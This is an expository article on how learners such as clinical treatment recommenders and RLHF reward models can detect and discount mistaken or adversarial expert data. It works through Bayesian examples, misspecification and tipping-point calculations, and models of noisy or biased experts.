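# Modelling an expert's behaviour to detect and discount misleading expert data

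## How expert data can mislead a learner

Many machine-learning systems learn a task from an expert, which may be a person, a hand-built controller or an already trained model. The expert demonstrates the task or judges others' attempts at it, and the system adjusts to match. This saves designers from writing out rules for the task, but the system learns the expert's faults along with the expert's skill. One remedy is for the system to model how the expert behaves and use that model to decide how much weight to give each piece of the expert's data.

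Doctors treat sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a treatment recommender on hospital records from a cohort of 12,305 sepsis patients, 2,663 of whom died. For every four-hour interval, the data give the patient's condition as 48 features and the dose of each treatment on a five-step scale, so in effect the clinician picked one of 25 combinations. Because a recommender cannot experiment on patients, it has to learn from what clinicians did. But clinicians differ in expertise and follow different local guidelines, and some current fluid and vasopressor practices harm some patients.

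Early systems of this kind copied every recorded action as if it were the best one. Later systems copied only the actions that led to good outcomes. Perera and colleagues reject both approaches, because a patient can survive a bad decision or die after several good ones. Judging treatments by outcome may therefore label the same treatment for the same condition good in one patient's record and bad in another's. A treatment may also have been the best available at the time even if the patient got worse on it.

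### The parties and the data

The learner is the agent in training, here the recommender, which must decide how much to rely on the expert's data. The expert is any source that the learner's designers treat as knowing the task, whether or not it deserves that trust. The usual definition assumes that the expert is proficient, which is in doubt here. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), for example, defines the expert as one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rule may be random, so a clinician who gives extra fluid to seven in ten patients of a certain kind has a policy, as does one who gives it to all of them. The expert policy is the rule the expert actually follows, and the expert model is the learner's estimate of it.

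A demonstration is a record of situations and the actions the expert took in them, like the sepsis data. Often the learner gets less than that, and may see an outcome, the visible result of an action, without seeing the action. Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, had this problem with the records of 78 children on ECMO, a machine that supports patients whose heart or lungs are failing. The raw data did not explicitly record what the clinicians had done, so the team inferred it. If a child's arterial oxygen pressure rose by more than 25 mmHg from one hour to the next, they assumed a clinician had acted to raise it. The threshold excludes sensor noise and small fluctuations, but it cannot distinguish a child who improved sharply unaided from one whom a clinician had helped.

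The remaining kind of data is the preference label, an expert's statement that one of two behaviours or answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a scoring model to such labels and then train a language model towards high scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a person asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The label records which answer the person preferred but not why. The preferred answer was more up to date but also much longer, so the label fits an annotator who knows South African politics and one who likes long answers equally well.

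### Copying, and learning by trial

In imitation learning, a learner acquires a policy by copying an expert's observed behaviour. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as a prediction problem. The learner takes recorded pairs of situation *s* and action *a* and looks for the policy π that makes those actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over all the pairs. It then uses that policy in new situations.

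Cloning can fail even with a flawless expert. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* that the learner trains on situations produced by the expert's actions but then has to act in situations produced by its own. A small error can put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no example of how to recover.

Cloning a flawed expert poses a further problem, because the quantity that cloning maximises does not depend on whether the expert's actions worked. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, illustrates this with statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. If the doctors in a medical community prescribe statins by cholesterol level alone, a learner that clones them perfectly will do the same. No number of heart attacks in the records will change that, because heart attacks do not enter the calculation.

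Learning by trial does take results into account, and its simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. (The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines.) In each round the learner picks one of a fixed set of actions with unknown payoffs and sees the payoff of that action only. A standard example is a doctor choosing among treatments for one similar patient after another. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, presents the bandit as a simple framework for decisions over time under uncertainty. The measure of failure is regret, the total payoff the best action would have brought minus the total the learner got. Because no choice changes the situation in the next round, the bandit makes it easy to isolate the effect of expert data. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, use it to study a learner that sees an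 expert's outcomes without the actions behind them.

### Bayes' rule on one prescription

A learner that does not know how a task works can hold several hypotheses about how actions lead to outcomes. Each hypothesis is a world. The learner gives every world a probability and uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities when data arrive. It multiplies each world's old probability by the probability that this world would have produced the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The revised probabilities are the posterior.

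Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to drug A and drug B being the better one. It then observes a clinician prescribe A, and it models this clinician as picking the better drug nine times in ten. The probability of seeing A prescribed is 0.9 if A is better and 0.1 if B is better, so the posterior probability that A is better is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 90%.

All of that movement, from 50% to 90%, rests on the assumption about the clinician.

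### How an expert goes wrong

An expert's data can mislead a learner for very different reasons, and each reason leaves different signs depending on what the learner can observe.

| Fault | In outcomes | In demonstrations | In preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Good results with some bad ones scattered among them | Occasional odd actions that do not recur in the same situation | The same pair gets different answers on different days, above all when the two are close |
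| Steady incompetence | Results that stay mediocre | The same poor action every time, as orderly as skill | Consistent labels that follow the wrong feature, such as length |
| Competence in some situations only | Good results for some kinds of case, bad for others | Sound actions on familiar ground, poor ones off it | Accurate on some topics and near chance on others |
| A different goal | Results that are good by some other measure | Skilful actions towards an end the designers did not choose | A coherent ranking that conflicts with the intended one |
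| Deliberate deception | Results that resemble those of good behaviour in some false world | Mostly sound actions, with bad ones placed where they do most damage | Honest labels where someone can check, reversed ones elsewhere |

A mistaken expert shares the intended goal but has at least one of the faults in the first three rows. An adversarial expert, in the last row, supplies data to make the learner do badly. An expert with a different goal is neither mistaken nor adversarial, since they may be highly competent and wish the learner no harm.

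Random mistakes are the mildest fault because they tend to average out as data accumulate, provided the expert is right more often than wrong. Consistent incompetence does not average out. If a medical community does not know how to treat a disease, ten times as many of its records will teach the learner to copy the wrong treatment more exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bias towards longer answers and a bias towards fluent but false ones among the common sources of error in preference data. Annotators who share these biases will agree closely with one another even when their judgements are wrong.

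An expert whose competence varies by task is hard to model, because no single reliability rating fits. Liu and colleagues point out that one annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. Competence also varies between the people who contribute to a dataset. Driving data, for example, come from drivers of widely varying skill, and according to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a learner that treats them all as perfect experts can drive unsafely.

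An expert's faults can be hard to tell apart. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preference labels for two simulated robot-hand datasets with the true reward for the task. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other, whereas random labelling would contradict it about half the time. The paper treats the disagreement as noise, but careless labelling alone should not push the figure much above 50%, so it seems at least possible that the labellers were consistently judging something else, such as how smooth the movement looked. They could have misread what they saw (incompetence) or cared about smoothness (a different goal), and the percentage would not show which. Demonstrations have a similar weakness. Zare and colleagues note that a single policy can be optimal for infinitely many reward functions, so a learner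 can infer only a limited amount about intent, even from a complete record of behaviour.

### Estimating the expert along with the task

If the clinician who prescribed drug A had picked at random, the prescription would leave the learner's probability that A is better at 50%, where it began. If the clinician were a saboteur who picks the worse drug nine times in ten, the same prescription would lower that probability to 10%. The same sample supports different conclusions depending on who produced it and how, so the learner has to estimate the expert policy along with the task.

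The learner can use the same rule to update its estimates of both the drug and the clinician. Suppose it starts with an 80% probability that the clinician is the good one and 20% that he is the saboteur. When the clinician prescribes drug A, the probability that A is better rises to 74%. The probability that the clinician is the good one stays at 80%, because the learner started with each drug equally likely to be better, which made either clinician equally likely to choose A. Suppose also that the better drug cures 80% of patients and the worse one 40%. If this patient recovers, the probability that A is better rises to 85%, and the probability that the clinician is the good one rises to 87%. If the patient does not recover, the two probabilities fall to 49% and 63%.

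Robust statistical methods assume that some fraction of the samples (the contamination share) is bad, and they trim or cap those that lie far from the rest without modelling where they came from. This works against scattered errors, but the samples of a consistently incompetent expert can make up most of the data. Trimming then leaves the bad samples in place and may remove the few good ones.

### Believe, down-weight, reject or invert

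Once the learner has an estimate of the expert, it can handle a sample in one of four ways. It can accept the sample at full weight, give it less weight than one from a better source, reject it, or invert it, treating the expert's choice as evidence against the option chosen.

For preference labels, a single number can describe annotators ranging from reliable to misleading. In a model that Liu and colleagues describe, an annotator prefers the better of two answers with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the gap in quality between the answers and β is the annotator's reliability. Because β may be negative, it can serve as a trust parameter. With a gap of 1, an annotator with β = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, so the learner can mostly trust the label. At β = 0.5 the figure is 62%, and the label deserves much less weight. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random. At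 β = −2 the annotator picks the better answer only 12% of the time, so the label is as informative as one from the β = 2 annotator once the learner reverses it.

Rejecting suspect data can change the result considerably, even though it seems cautious. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from human feedback data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so the removed annotators were not a random sample of the original group. Consistency alone cannot show whether the new verdicts are closer to the truth, since a consistently incompetent annotator would pass the same filter.

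Inversion depends the most on the expert model being right. The learner needs good evidence that the expert is wrong more often than chance, because if it is mistaken, it turns sound data into harmful data. Inversion also helps less when there are more options. Knowing which of two answers is worse identifies the better one, but a learner that is certain the clinician chose badly from the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis records still has 24 left to choose from.

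## What happens when every expert sample is believed

Accepting every sample at full weight means assuming that the expert always takes the best action. A learner that assumes this can learn from outcomes even when it never sees the actions behind them. For each world it considers possible, it works out the best action and how often that action would produce each outcome. It then uses Bayes' rule to favour the worlds whose best action makes the observed outcomes more likely. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that if the expert really is flawless, then with enough outcomes the learner rules out every world whose best action would give a different pattern of outcomes from the one observed. The remaining worlds keep their prior probabilities relative to one another.

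Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. If the expert makes mistakes, the naive learner's model is misspecified even when its list of possible worlds includes the true one, because the model assumes that the expert is flawless in every world.

### Two worlds and a fallible expert

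Suppose there are two actions and two worlds, which the learner starts out thinking equally likely. World 1 is the true one.

| | A succeeds | B succeeds | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 (true) | 90% | 20% | A |
| World 2 | 30% | 60% | B |

The expert errs half the time, taking B instead of A, so 55% of outcomes are successes (half of 90% plus half of 20%). Suppose the learner sees 100 outcomes, 55 of them successes.

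The learner assumes that every outcome comes from the best action, so it expects a 90% success rate in World 1 and 60% in World 2. The observed sequence has probability 0.9^55 × 0.1^45 in World 1 and 0.6^55 × 0.4^45 in World 2. The second probability is (0.6/0.9)^55 × (0.4/0.1)^45, or about 2.6 × 10^17, times the first. The learner is therefore almost certain that it is in World 2 and picks B, which in fact succeeds 20% of the time. It would have done much better by choosing between A and B at random, as the expert in effect did.

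Failures mislead the learner because each one divides the odds of World 1 by 4, while each success multiplies them by only 1.5. It takes more than three successes to offset one failure. A learner that allowed for mistakes could at least consider the correct explanation, which is World 1 with a careless expert. The natural remedy is to estimate the world and the expert together.

### Which world wins in the long run

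The general result uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If outcome *y* really occurs with frequency *q*(*y*), and a hypothesis gives it probability *p*(*y*), the divergence is

D(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)],

with the sum running over all outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order matters, and here the real frequencies come first.

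The divergence enters through the logarithm of the likelihood. After *N* outcomes, the naive learner's log-likelihood for a world is the sum of log *p*(*y*) over the outcomes, where *p* describes the best action in that world. Divide by *N*, and by the law of large numbers the result approaches Σ *q*(*y*) log *p*(*y*). This equals −H(*q*) − D(*q* ‖ *p*), where H(*q*) is the entropy of the observed outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The entropy is the same whichever world the learner is scoring, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them. Writing *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the best action's outcomes in World 1 and World 2, the odds of World 2 over World 1 come to roughly

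prior odds × e^(*N* × [D(*q* ‖ *p*₁) − D(*q* ‖ *p*₂)]).

In the example, the divergence is 0.406 for World 1 and 0.005 for World 2. The difference is 0.401, and e^(100 × 0.401) is again about 10^17.

The posterior settles on whichever world has best-action outcomes closest to those observed, which need not be the true one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of one or more hypotheses, but need not converge. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended the analysis to much richer families of hypotheses and showed that the posterior again concentrates near the points of smallest KL divergence.

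A good prior does not help for long. If the learner had started with odds of a thousand to one in favour of World 1, about 17 of these outcomes would have brought the odds to even. Jewson notes that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but that more data generally cannot fix a misspecified model.

### The tipping point

Jarne Ornia and colleagues state a threshold for how many errors the learner can tolerate from an adversarial expert, but the printed condition appears to contain typos. Both parts of its mixture have the same symbol, and the inequality describes the case where the true world fits better. Their ε also changes meaning, from the share of bad samples to the share of good ones. It is simpler to derive the condition afresh.

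Let *c* be the contamination share and *r* the distribution of outcomes among the bad samples. The learner then sees *q* = (1 − *c*)*p*₁ + *c r*. It ends up in World 2 when D(*q* ‖ *p*₂) is smaller than D(*q* ‖ *p*₁). Subtracting one from the other removes the terms that involve only *q*, and what remains is the condition

Σ *q*(*y*) log [*p*₁(*y*) / *p*₂(*y*)] < 0.

The left side is the average evidence for World 1 in one sample. Call that average *G* for a sound sample, and call *L* the average evidence against World 1 in a bad one. The condition becomes (1 − *c*)*G* < *cL*, and the tipping point is

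*c*\* = *G* / (*G* + *L*).

In the example, *G* = 0.9 × log 1.5 − 0.1 × log 4 = 0.226 and *L* = 0.8 × log 4 − 0.2 × log 1.5 = 1.028 (natural logarithms). One error therefore outweighs about four and a half correct choices, and *c*\* is 18%. Equivalently, the learner goes wrong if the success rate falls below 77.4%. The next table gives the odds when successes occur at exactly their expected rate.

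| Expert's error rate | Success rate | Odds after 100 outcomes | Odds after 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 7 × 10^9 to 1 for World 1 | 10^98 to 1 for World 1 |
| 10% | 83% | 24,000 to 1 for World 1 | 10^44 to 1 for World 1 |
| 18% | 77.4% | about even | about even |
| 20% | 76% | 12 to 1 for World 2 | 5 × 10^10 to 1 for World 2 |
| 30% | 69% | 3 million to 1 for World 2 | 10^65 to 1 for World 2 |
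| 50% | 55% | 3 × 10^17 to 1 for World 2 | 10^174 to 1 for World 2 |

Even an expert who is right four times in five produces data that eventually make the learner confident in the wrong world.

The same steps apply to any task with a manageable list of worlds. The first step is to find the best action in each world and its distribution of outcomes. The next is to take each world in turn as the true one, guess what the expert's errors would look like there, and compute *c*\* against every rival. The smallest *c*\* among rivals with a different best action is the error rate to worry about. Rivals with the same best action do no harm, since a learner that wrongly settles on one still acts correctly.

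### Why more data makes the error more confident

The odds in each column of the table come from repeated multiplication. Past the tipping point, each record on average multiplies the odds of the wrong world by a factor above one (about 1.5 when the expert errs half the time), so those odds grow exponentially with the number of records. The expert's errors lower the success rate in every batch, and the learner can attribute a low success rate only to World 2.

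One common adjustment is to temper the likelihood, which means raising it to a power *w* below one so that each sample counts for less. Jewson describes this as a guard against overconfidence, and it does reduce the confidence here. With *w* = 0.1, odds of 10^17 to 1 become about 55 to 1. But the odds still favour World 2, and the tipping point stays at 18%, because tempering multiplies the evidence for both worlds by the same number. Tempering helped more in the regression experiments of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), where standard Bayesian learning performed very badly when the model was wrong and a version that set *w* automatically did far better. In those experiments the posterior was spread over many poor hypotheses when a good one was available, whereas the naive learner fails because the closest hypothesis is itself wrong.

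Another option is to replace the KL divergence. Jewson reviews updates built on other distances, including total variation, which for a success rate is the difference between the two percentages. With total variation, the learner switches worlds when successes fall below 75%, halfway between 90% and 60%. This raises the tipping point from 18% to 21%, which seems a small gain.

With 100 outcomes, the learner probably could not tell that something is wrong, because it saw 55 successes and World 2 leads it to expect 60, give or take about 5. With 10,000 outcomes, the shortfall would be ten standard deviations, and a simple check of fit would show that neither world explains the data. Even that check fails if the expert errs 43% of the time, because the success rate is then 60%, the same rate a flawless expert would achieve in World 2. *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) uses a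 similar coincidence to prove an impossibility result. It constructs two bandit problems with different best actions but identically distributed past data. The data are useful in one problem and misleading in the other, so a learner with no other information cannot benefit from them in the first without risking being misled in the second.

### Recovering by trial

A learner that also acts for itself gets evidence from its own trials. Once it starts choosing B, it finds that B succeeds only 20% of the time, rather than the 60% it expected. Each trial of B provides about 0.33 units of evidence for World 1, so the learner needs about 120 trials to offset 100 misleading records, and about 1,200 to offset 1,000. Each of those trials yields an average of 0.7 fewer successes than choosing A would. If the learner also keeps taking in one expert outcome for every trial of its own, it never recovers,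 because each expert outcome provides 0.40 units of evidence against World 1.

To recover, the learner must also choose actions that can expose its mistake. If B also succeeded 60% of the time in World 1, the expert would have to err more than 42% of the time to mislead the learner. But a learner that wrongly believed it was in World 2 would see B succeed as often as it expected, so it could discover its mistake only by trying A.

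Thompson sampling, a common rule for bandits, rarely tries A. The learner draws one world at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best there, so it tries A only when it draws World 1. Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studies this weakness in learners that start from recorded data. Chen prefers information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss from an action against how much the learner expects to learn from the result. The learner can therefore test an action that looks inferior. I would not expect this to help much at odds of 10^17 to 1, because a learner that sure of World 2 also expects to learn almost nothing from trying A.

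### Tests with mistaken and adversarial experts

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested naive learners on a larger version of this problem, with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions. Each outcome was a whole number from −50 to 50, and the reward equalled the outcome. They generated each action's outcome distribution by adding random noise to a uniform one, so the worlds were all different but hard to tell apart. Each learner first updated on the expert's outcomes as if they all came from the best action, then chose its own actions by Thompson sampling.

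The mistaken expert sometimes took the best action and otherwise picked at random among the other 49. At worst, the learner did no better with this expert's data than without it. As the share of sound samples rose, the true world became the closest match and the learner's average regret still fell to zero, though much more slowly than with a flawless expert.

The adversarial expert replaced some of the sound outcomes with outcomes from the best action of a false world. The team chose the false world whose best action would yield the least reward in the true world. The learner's regret rose above that of a learner with no expert data when most of the samples were bad, but it again reached zero when most were sound.

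The mistaken expert did far less harm in these tests than in the two-world example, probably because the errors didn't consistently favour one false world. They were random picks among 49 noisy actions, which together form a nearly flat distribution that doesn't resemble any particular world. The two-world example has only two actions, so every error is a B and makes the same false world more probable.

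### When small error rates are harmless

If the list of worlds is finite and their best actions give different outcomes, the true world is strictly closest to a flawless expert's data. A small share of errors changes the divergences only slightly, so the true world normally stays closest and the errors just slow the learner down. In the two-world example, if the expert errs 10% of the time, the learner needs a little over twice as many outcomes to reach the same confidence.

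But the safe margin can be very small. If B succeeded 85% of the time in World 2 instead of 60%, the tipping point would drop from 18% to 3.4%, and the learner would still choose an action that works 20% of the time. If A never failed in World 1, there would be no margin, because a single failure would rule World 1 out. Jewson attributes this sensitivity to the logarithm, which grows without limit as the probability of an observed outcome approaches zero.

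Mistakes of this kind can only lower the success rate, so they cannot draw the learner towards a rival world where the best action succeeds more often than A really does. If the best action has the same outcome probabilities in every world, expert outcomes leave the posterior unchanged, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues show. For example, if a doctor knows that the better of two drugs cures 80% of patients but not which drug it is, a list of cures and failures without the prescriptions cannot help the doctor identify it, whether or not the list's author is honest.

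Being on the safe side of the tipping point protects the learner only in the long run. At an error rate of 15%, a learner with 100 outcomes still has about a 30% chance of favouring World 2, and about an 11% chance of favouring it by more than 100 to 1. With 1,000 outcomes, the chance of favouring it at all falls to about 5%. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, found the same pattern with a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, one that it lands heads 42% of the time and the other that it does so 60% of the time. The 42% hypothesis is closer to the truth and is eventually favoured. Yet in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis had a posterior probability above 99%, and the chance of this stayed above 1% until the number of tosses passed 11,611.

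Theory from neighbouring fields suggests that small modelling errors mostly do limited harm, with exceptions. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that when a learner infers a person's goals from behaviour, small adversarial biases in that behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goals. They also identify reasonable assumptions under which the error in the inferred goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, show that people who learn which of two states is true from private signals and one another's choices almost surely learn correctly when everyone's model is approximately right.

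A single learner who slightly misreads a stream of independent signals ends up approximately right, by Berk's theorem. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) show in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* that this can fail in a population whose members learn mostly by watching one another. An arbitrarily small misjudgement of other people's tastes can then leave everyone certain of the same false state, whatever the truth. This happens because people's behaviour comes to depend on what they believe and only indirectly on the facts. With a finite number of states there is a safe level of misjudgement, but it shrinks towards zero as the number of states grows. A learner that trains on clinicians who mostly copy one another could have a similar problem, because thousands of their records may contain little independent evidence about which treatment works.

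## Choosing what the model of the expert should contain

The naive learner fails because it assumes the expert never makes mistakes. Correcting this requires deciding which kinds of expert the learner will consider possible. If it considers too few, it will misread any expert who falls outside them, and if it considers too many, almost any data will fit and it will discover little. The choice also depends on the available data, because some models need only outcomes, while others need the expert's actions or answers that someone can check.

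### A free distribution over actions

The most permissive model gives each action *a* an unknown probability π(*a*) and assumes nothing about why the expert favours some actions over others. The learner starts from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over all the values π could have. The prior has one positive number α(*a*) for each action, and these numbers work like imaginary past observations. If the learner then sees the expert act *N* times and take action *a* on *n*(*a*) of those occasions, its estimate becomes

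π(*a*) = [α(*a*) + *n*(*a*)] / [Σ α(*b*) + *N*],

with the sum running over all actions *b*. Suppose α is 1 for each of the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis records. If 30 of 75 similar patients got the same combination, the learner puts its probability at 31/100, somewhat below the raw 40%.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose this model for a learner that sees outcomes without actions. In a given world, the probability of an outcome *y* is then Σ π(*a*) *p*(*y* | *a*), an average over actions weighted by π. The naive learner uses the special case in which π puts all its weight on the best action. If π is unrestricted, the 55% success rate from the two-world example fits World 1 if the expert takes A half the time, and World 2 if the expert takes B five times in six.

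The model covers a flawless expert, a careless one and a saboteur who always picks the worst action. But it assumes that the policy stays fixed and that every outcome comes from a real action, so the expert cannot invent outcomes.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the world and the expert's policy independent priors. The main weakness of this model is that it cannot represent competence. A competent doctor prescribes whichever drug is better, so the doctor's policy depends on the world. Under independent priors, a prescription of drug A is equally probable whichever drug is better, so the learner would learn nothing about which drug works from a thousand prescriptions without results. A designer could fix this by using a different Dirichlet prior in each world. For example, if the doctor probably gets it right about 80% of the time, the designer could set α to 8 for the better drug and 2 for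 the other.

A free distribution also needs a separate π for every situation. That is manageable in a bandit, where the situation never changes, but with 48 measurements per patient, hardly any situation occurs twice.

### Noisy rationality

The most widely used expert model ties the expert's choices to how good the options are:

P(*a*) = exp(β*V*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*V*(*b*)).

Here *V*(*a*) is the value of action *a* by the expert's own goal, including its later consequences, and β measures how reliably the expert picks the more valuable action. Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality. For two actions whose values differ by 1, it gives:

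| β | Chance of the better action | Chance of the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

With two options, this is the formula for preference labels from the first section. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) applies the same form to demonstrations, comparisons and a person's decision about when to stop a robot. Under this model, bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. With two options and β = 1, the expert chooses the worse option about 48% of the time if it is worth 0.1 less than the better one, but only 5% of the time if it is worth 3 less. Because the expert's choices depend on the options' values, the learner can get evidence about those values from the choices without seeing any results.

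*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula by assuming only that the expert's choices fall short of the best, on average, by no more than a set amount. The noisy-rational distribution has the highest entropy of the many that satisfy this assumption, which means it adds the least beyond it. A larger permitted shortfall gives a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible. In random-utility models, which are common in marketing research, people misjudge each option's value by a random amount and then pick whichever looks best.

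**Setting β.** Only the product of β and the difference in value can be inferred from an expert's choices, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out for preference labels. An expert with β = 5 and a value gap of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and a gap of 5, so setting β requires information beyond the choices. Ghosal and colleagues calibrate β by giving people a known goal, asking them to act on it, and picking the β that makes their choices most probable.

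In simulated navigation tasks, 20 calibration responses were enough for the learner to do about as well as one that knew the true β. When the simulated expert was very noisy, the learner did much better than one that assumed β = 1. Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who had to steer with slippery controls when giving demonstrations. Fitting β helped with these demonstrations but mattered little for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly.

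If β can't be calibrated, it is safer to guess a low value. Suppose the expert picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. Under the true values, this slip has a probability of 27% if β = 1 and 0.7% if β = 5, so a learner that assumes β = 5 counts it about 40 times as heavily against those values. Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that a low guess leaves the true goal among the best-fitting ones if the expert never errs. Their proof omits the formula's denominator and does not hold in general, because a false goal can fit better if it makes the expert's choices beat the alternatives by a wider margin. Their simulations do support guessing low, since low guesses did much less damage than high ones.

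**Systematic errors.** A single β treats an expert's mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who takes a small reward nearby because a much larger one is too many steps ahead for them to consider. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, this kind of modelling error impaired the learner far more than the irrationality itself did.

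Ghosal and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that fitting β improved results for simulated experts who were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, though a learner with the right model of the bias often did much better. Fitting β did not help with experts who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The two papers' findings may conflict less than they seem to. *Human irrationality* kept β at 10, so some of the harm it reported could come from treating biased people as almost flawless.

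Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every preference label. A language model estimates the probability *D* that the label reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner uses

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *D*))),

where *t* is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half and *k* controls how sharply it drops. The estimate depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so a person who avoids a common trap keeps full weight. The team trained language models on simulated labels, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. The adjustment made the models choose the unbiased answer more often. But β stays between 0 and 1 here, so the method can ignore a label but never invert it. It also moves the question of trust from the annotator to the language model, whose judgements the team corrected using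 20 checked examples for each type of bias.

**Experts who are still learning.** Someone exploring film genres will watch films they turn out to dislike, and the rationality parameter β does not describe this exploration. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, it can learn which option they like best but has no guarantee of learning how much they like the others. If the person instead settles into noisy rationality with a known β, the frequencies of their choices reveal the relative values of all the options. Lasting noise is therefore useful, because if an expert never takes the second-best action, the observer cannot tell from their choices how close that action is to the best.

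### Separate deliberateness and knowledge

An expert can choose a bad action through carelessness or through a false belief. Noisy rationality treats both as noise. Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, separate them. Let θ be the list of true payoffs, one for each action. The expert does not know θ and acts on a belief ϑ, which equals θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1/λ for each action. The expert then chooses with probability

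P(*a*) = exp(βϑ(*a*)) / Σ exp(βϑ(*b*)).

Deliberateness, β, measures how consistently the expert acts on these beliefs, and knowledgeability, λ, measures how accurate the beliefs are.

The difference matters most when the learner has many demonstrations from one person. Suppose one of two drugs is better by 1, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a doctor has λ = 1 and a very high β. The doctor has a 24% chance of ranking the drugs wrongly, and if so prescribes the worse one every time. After one prescription of drug A, the learner is 76% sure that A is better, and after ten it is still 76% sure. A noisily rational doctor with β = 1.15 also errs 24% of the time, but independently for each patient, so ten prescriptions of A would give odds of about 100,000 to 1 that A is better. A learner that mistakes a false belief for noise can therefore become extremely confident when all its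 evidence reflects a single opinion.

Hao and colleagues build this model into Thompson sampling. Their informed version starts from the posterior

prior(θ) × Π P(*action* | θ) × P(*reward* | *action*, θ),

rescaled to add up to one, with the product running over the demonstrations. The reward term reflects how well each recorded action paid. The action term adds the fact that the expert chose it, averaged over the beliefs the expert might have held. After that, the learner acts for itself and updates on its own rewards as usual.

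The action term makes exact sampling difficult, so the team approximates it. In every round, the algorithm gives the demonstrations random weights and adds random noise to the rewards and the prior. It then uses the payoffs that best fit the altered data as one draw from the posterior. On a problem small enough for a near-exact calculation, the two methods had almost the same regret.

The experiments used ten demonstrations, followed by 1,000 rounds in which the learner acted for itself. One bandit had 5 unrelated actions, and another had 20 actions whose payoffs depended on 5 shared quantities. Hao and colleagues compared three learners, averaging each over 100 runs:

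- An uninformed learner ignored the demonstrations.
- A partially informed learner used the recorded rewards but treated the expert's choices as random (β = 0).
- The informed learner used both the rewards and the choices.

The partially informed learner had only slightly less regret than the uninformed one, and its regret barely changed with the expert's quality. The informed learner had much less regret, and its advantage grew with β and shrank as the expert's beliefs became less accurate. This makes sense with so few demonstrations, because ten noisy rewards provide little information about 20 actions, while the few actions a competent expert chose are a good shortlist. The team's regret bound likewise depends on how many different actions appear in the demonstrations and how likely the best action is to be among them.

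The method still beat both alternatives despite some errors in the expert model. It did so when the expert actually took the action they thought best with a fixed probability and otherwise picked at random, and when β was 10 but the learner assumed anything from 1 to 20. However, none of these experts was hostile. The model requires β to be at least zero, so it cannot represent someone who deliberately picks the worse action.

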